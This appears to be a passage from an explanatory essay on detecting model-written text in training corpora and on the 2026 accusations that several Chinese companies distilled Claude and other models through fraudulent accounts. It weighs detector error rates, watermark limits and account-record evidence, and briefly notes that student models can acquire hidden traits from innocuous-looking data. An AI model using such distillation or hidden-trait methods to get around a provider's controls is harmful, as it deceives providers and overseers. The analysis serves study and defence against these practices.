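Legal, clinical and encyclopaedic writing is naturally repetitive, and a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean documents flagged 21% of them in those fields. Setting the threshold on a separate sample of clean text from the same field lowered the false alarm rate to between 4% and 7%. Even this result is tentative, because most of the "human" documents were generated from templates.

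They also found that removing the suspicious parts of a corpus didn't improve a model trained on the rest, because the artificial text had done no measurable harm. When they removed three-quarters of the corpus, they began to delete the facts they wanted the model to learn, and its recall fell. They have not yet compared SynthSentry with existing detectors or tried it on text from a chain of models, the case that inspired it. There is more evidence about Open Pangram, the detector that Visokay and colleagues used to measure AI text on the web.

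Open Pangram's error rates give a rough idea of what filtering can achieve. Suppose models wrote a quarter of a corpus, and a detector catches 72% of their text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text. Removing everything it flags would cut the model-written share to about 9%, which would help a developer worried about collapse. But the filter would remove more of some kinds of human text than others. Open Pangram wrongly flags 28.5% of human bilingual pages, so a developer using it to protect rare material could lose some of that material.

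A detector also doesn't measure the quality of text. Some rephrased text is good training material, and a student model can acquire hidden traits from data that shows no visible sign of them. A watermark is more specific because it can link a passage to one company, but detecting it requires that company's key. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) adds that the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, and that the mark is weak in short passages, factual statements and code, where the model has few free choices.

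### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
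| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's product plans |

All of this evidence comes from account records, which can show who sent the requests, how many they sent, what they asked for and why. Some of the prompts attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is more useful for training a model than for solving a problem. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric. According to Anthropic, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

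The records can't show what a company did with the answers, and outsiders can't check them because Anthropic described the records without publishing them. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of influence. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth as many as the 800,000 examples it used to train its small Qwen student. Training on 150,000 exchanges is more than enough to leave a trace in a model, but we can't infer from that number how much of DeepSeek's progress came from Claude.

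Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method". It objects to unauthorised access and to competitors' use of the results. Fortune (2026) therefore asked where industry standard practice begins. Testing a model's outputs can't settle that question because it is about permission.

In September, a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader claims. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that distillation is the core of their AI development and "not merely a supplement". It also links specific student models to specific source models. For example, it states that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.

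Account records alone cannot prove those claims about training. The agencies may have other intelligence, but the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models, dates and skills without explaining how the agencies know that the data went into training, and they include no comparison of the models' outputs.

The entry on DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Neither model can have contributed to the original R1, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the stated period would still be wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such errors don't refute the main allegation, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

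In DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, Guo and colleagues had acknowledged, before either accusation, that the web pages in the base model's training data included answers from OpenAI's models. That could explain some resemblance to OpenAI's models without any direct copying. It doesn't explain the accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek's researchers, or show what DeepSeek used in later stages of training.

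Tests of the models themselves have so far added little. Rawat and colleagues included three Claude models among the possible sources of DeepSeek-R1's training data, but o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. Two of the Claude models came out after R1. For the third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers had only final answers, and their method had failed before when given only those. The result is therefore very weak evidence that R1 was not trained on Claude's outputs. The researchers did not test any model from Moonshot or MiniMax.

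Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to watermarking text from models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026. Most of the alleged copying in both accusations was earlier, so watermarks came too late to help detect it. Much of the alleged copying also targeted coding, where Claude's watermark is weakest.

A more direct test needs no watermark. Sander and colleagues found that when a teacher's owner has kept the exact text a student may have trained on, and has the student's weights, standard methods for detecting training examples can give p-values as low as $10^{-30}$. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have published the weights of major models. If Anthropic kept the answers it sent to the suspect accounts, it could measure how well those models predict them, and compare the result with Claude's answers to similar questions from other customers. A clear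 difference would connect the account records to the finished models. Anthropic's February post reports no such test.
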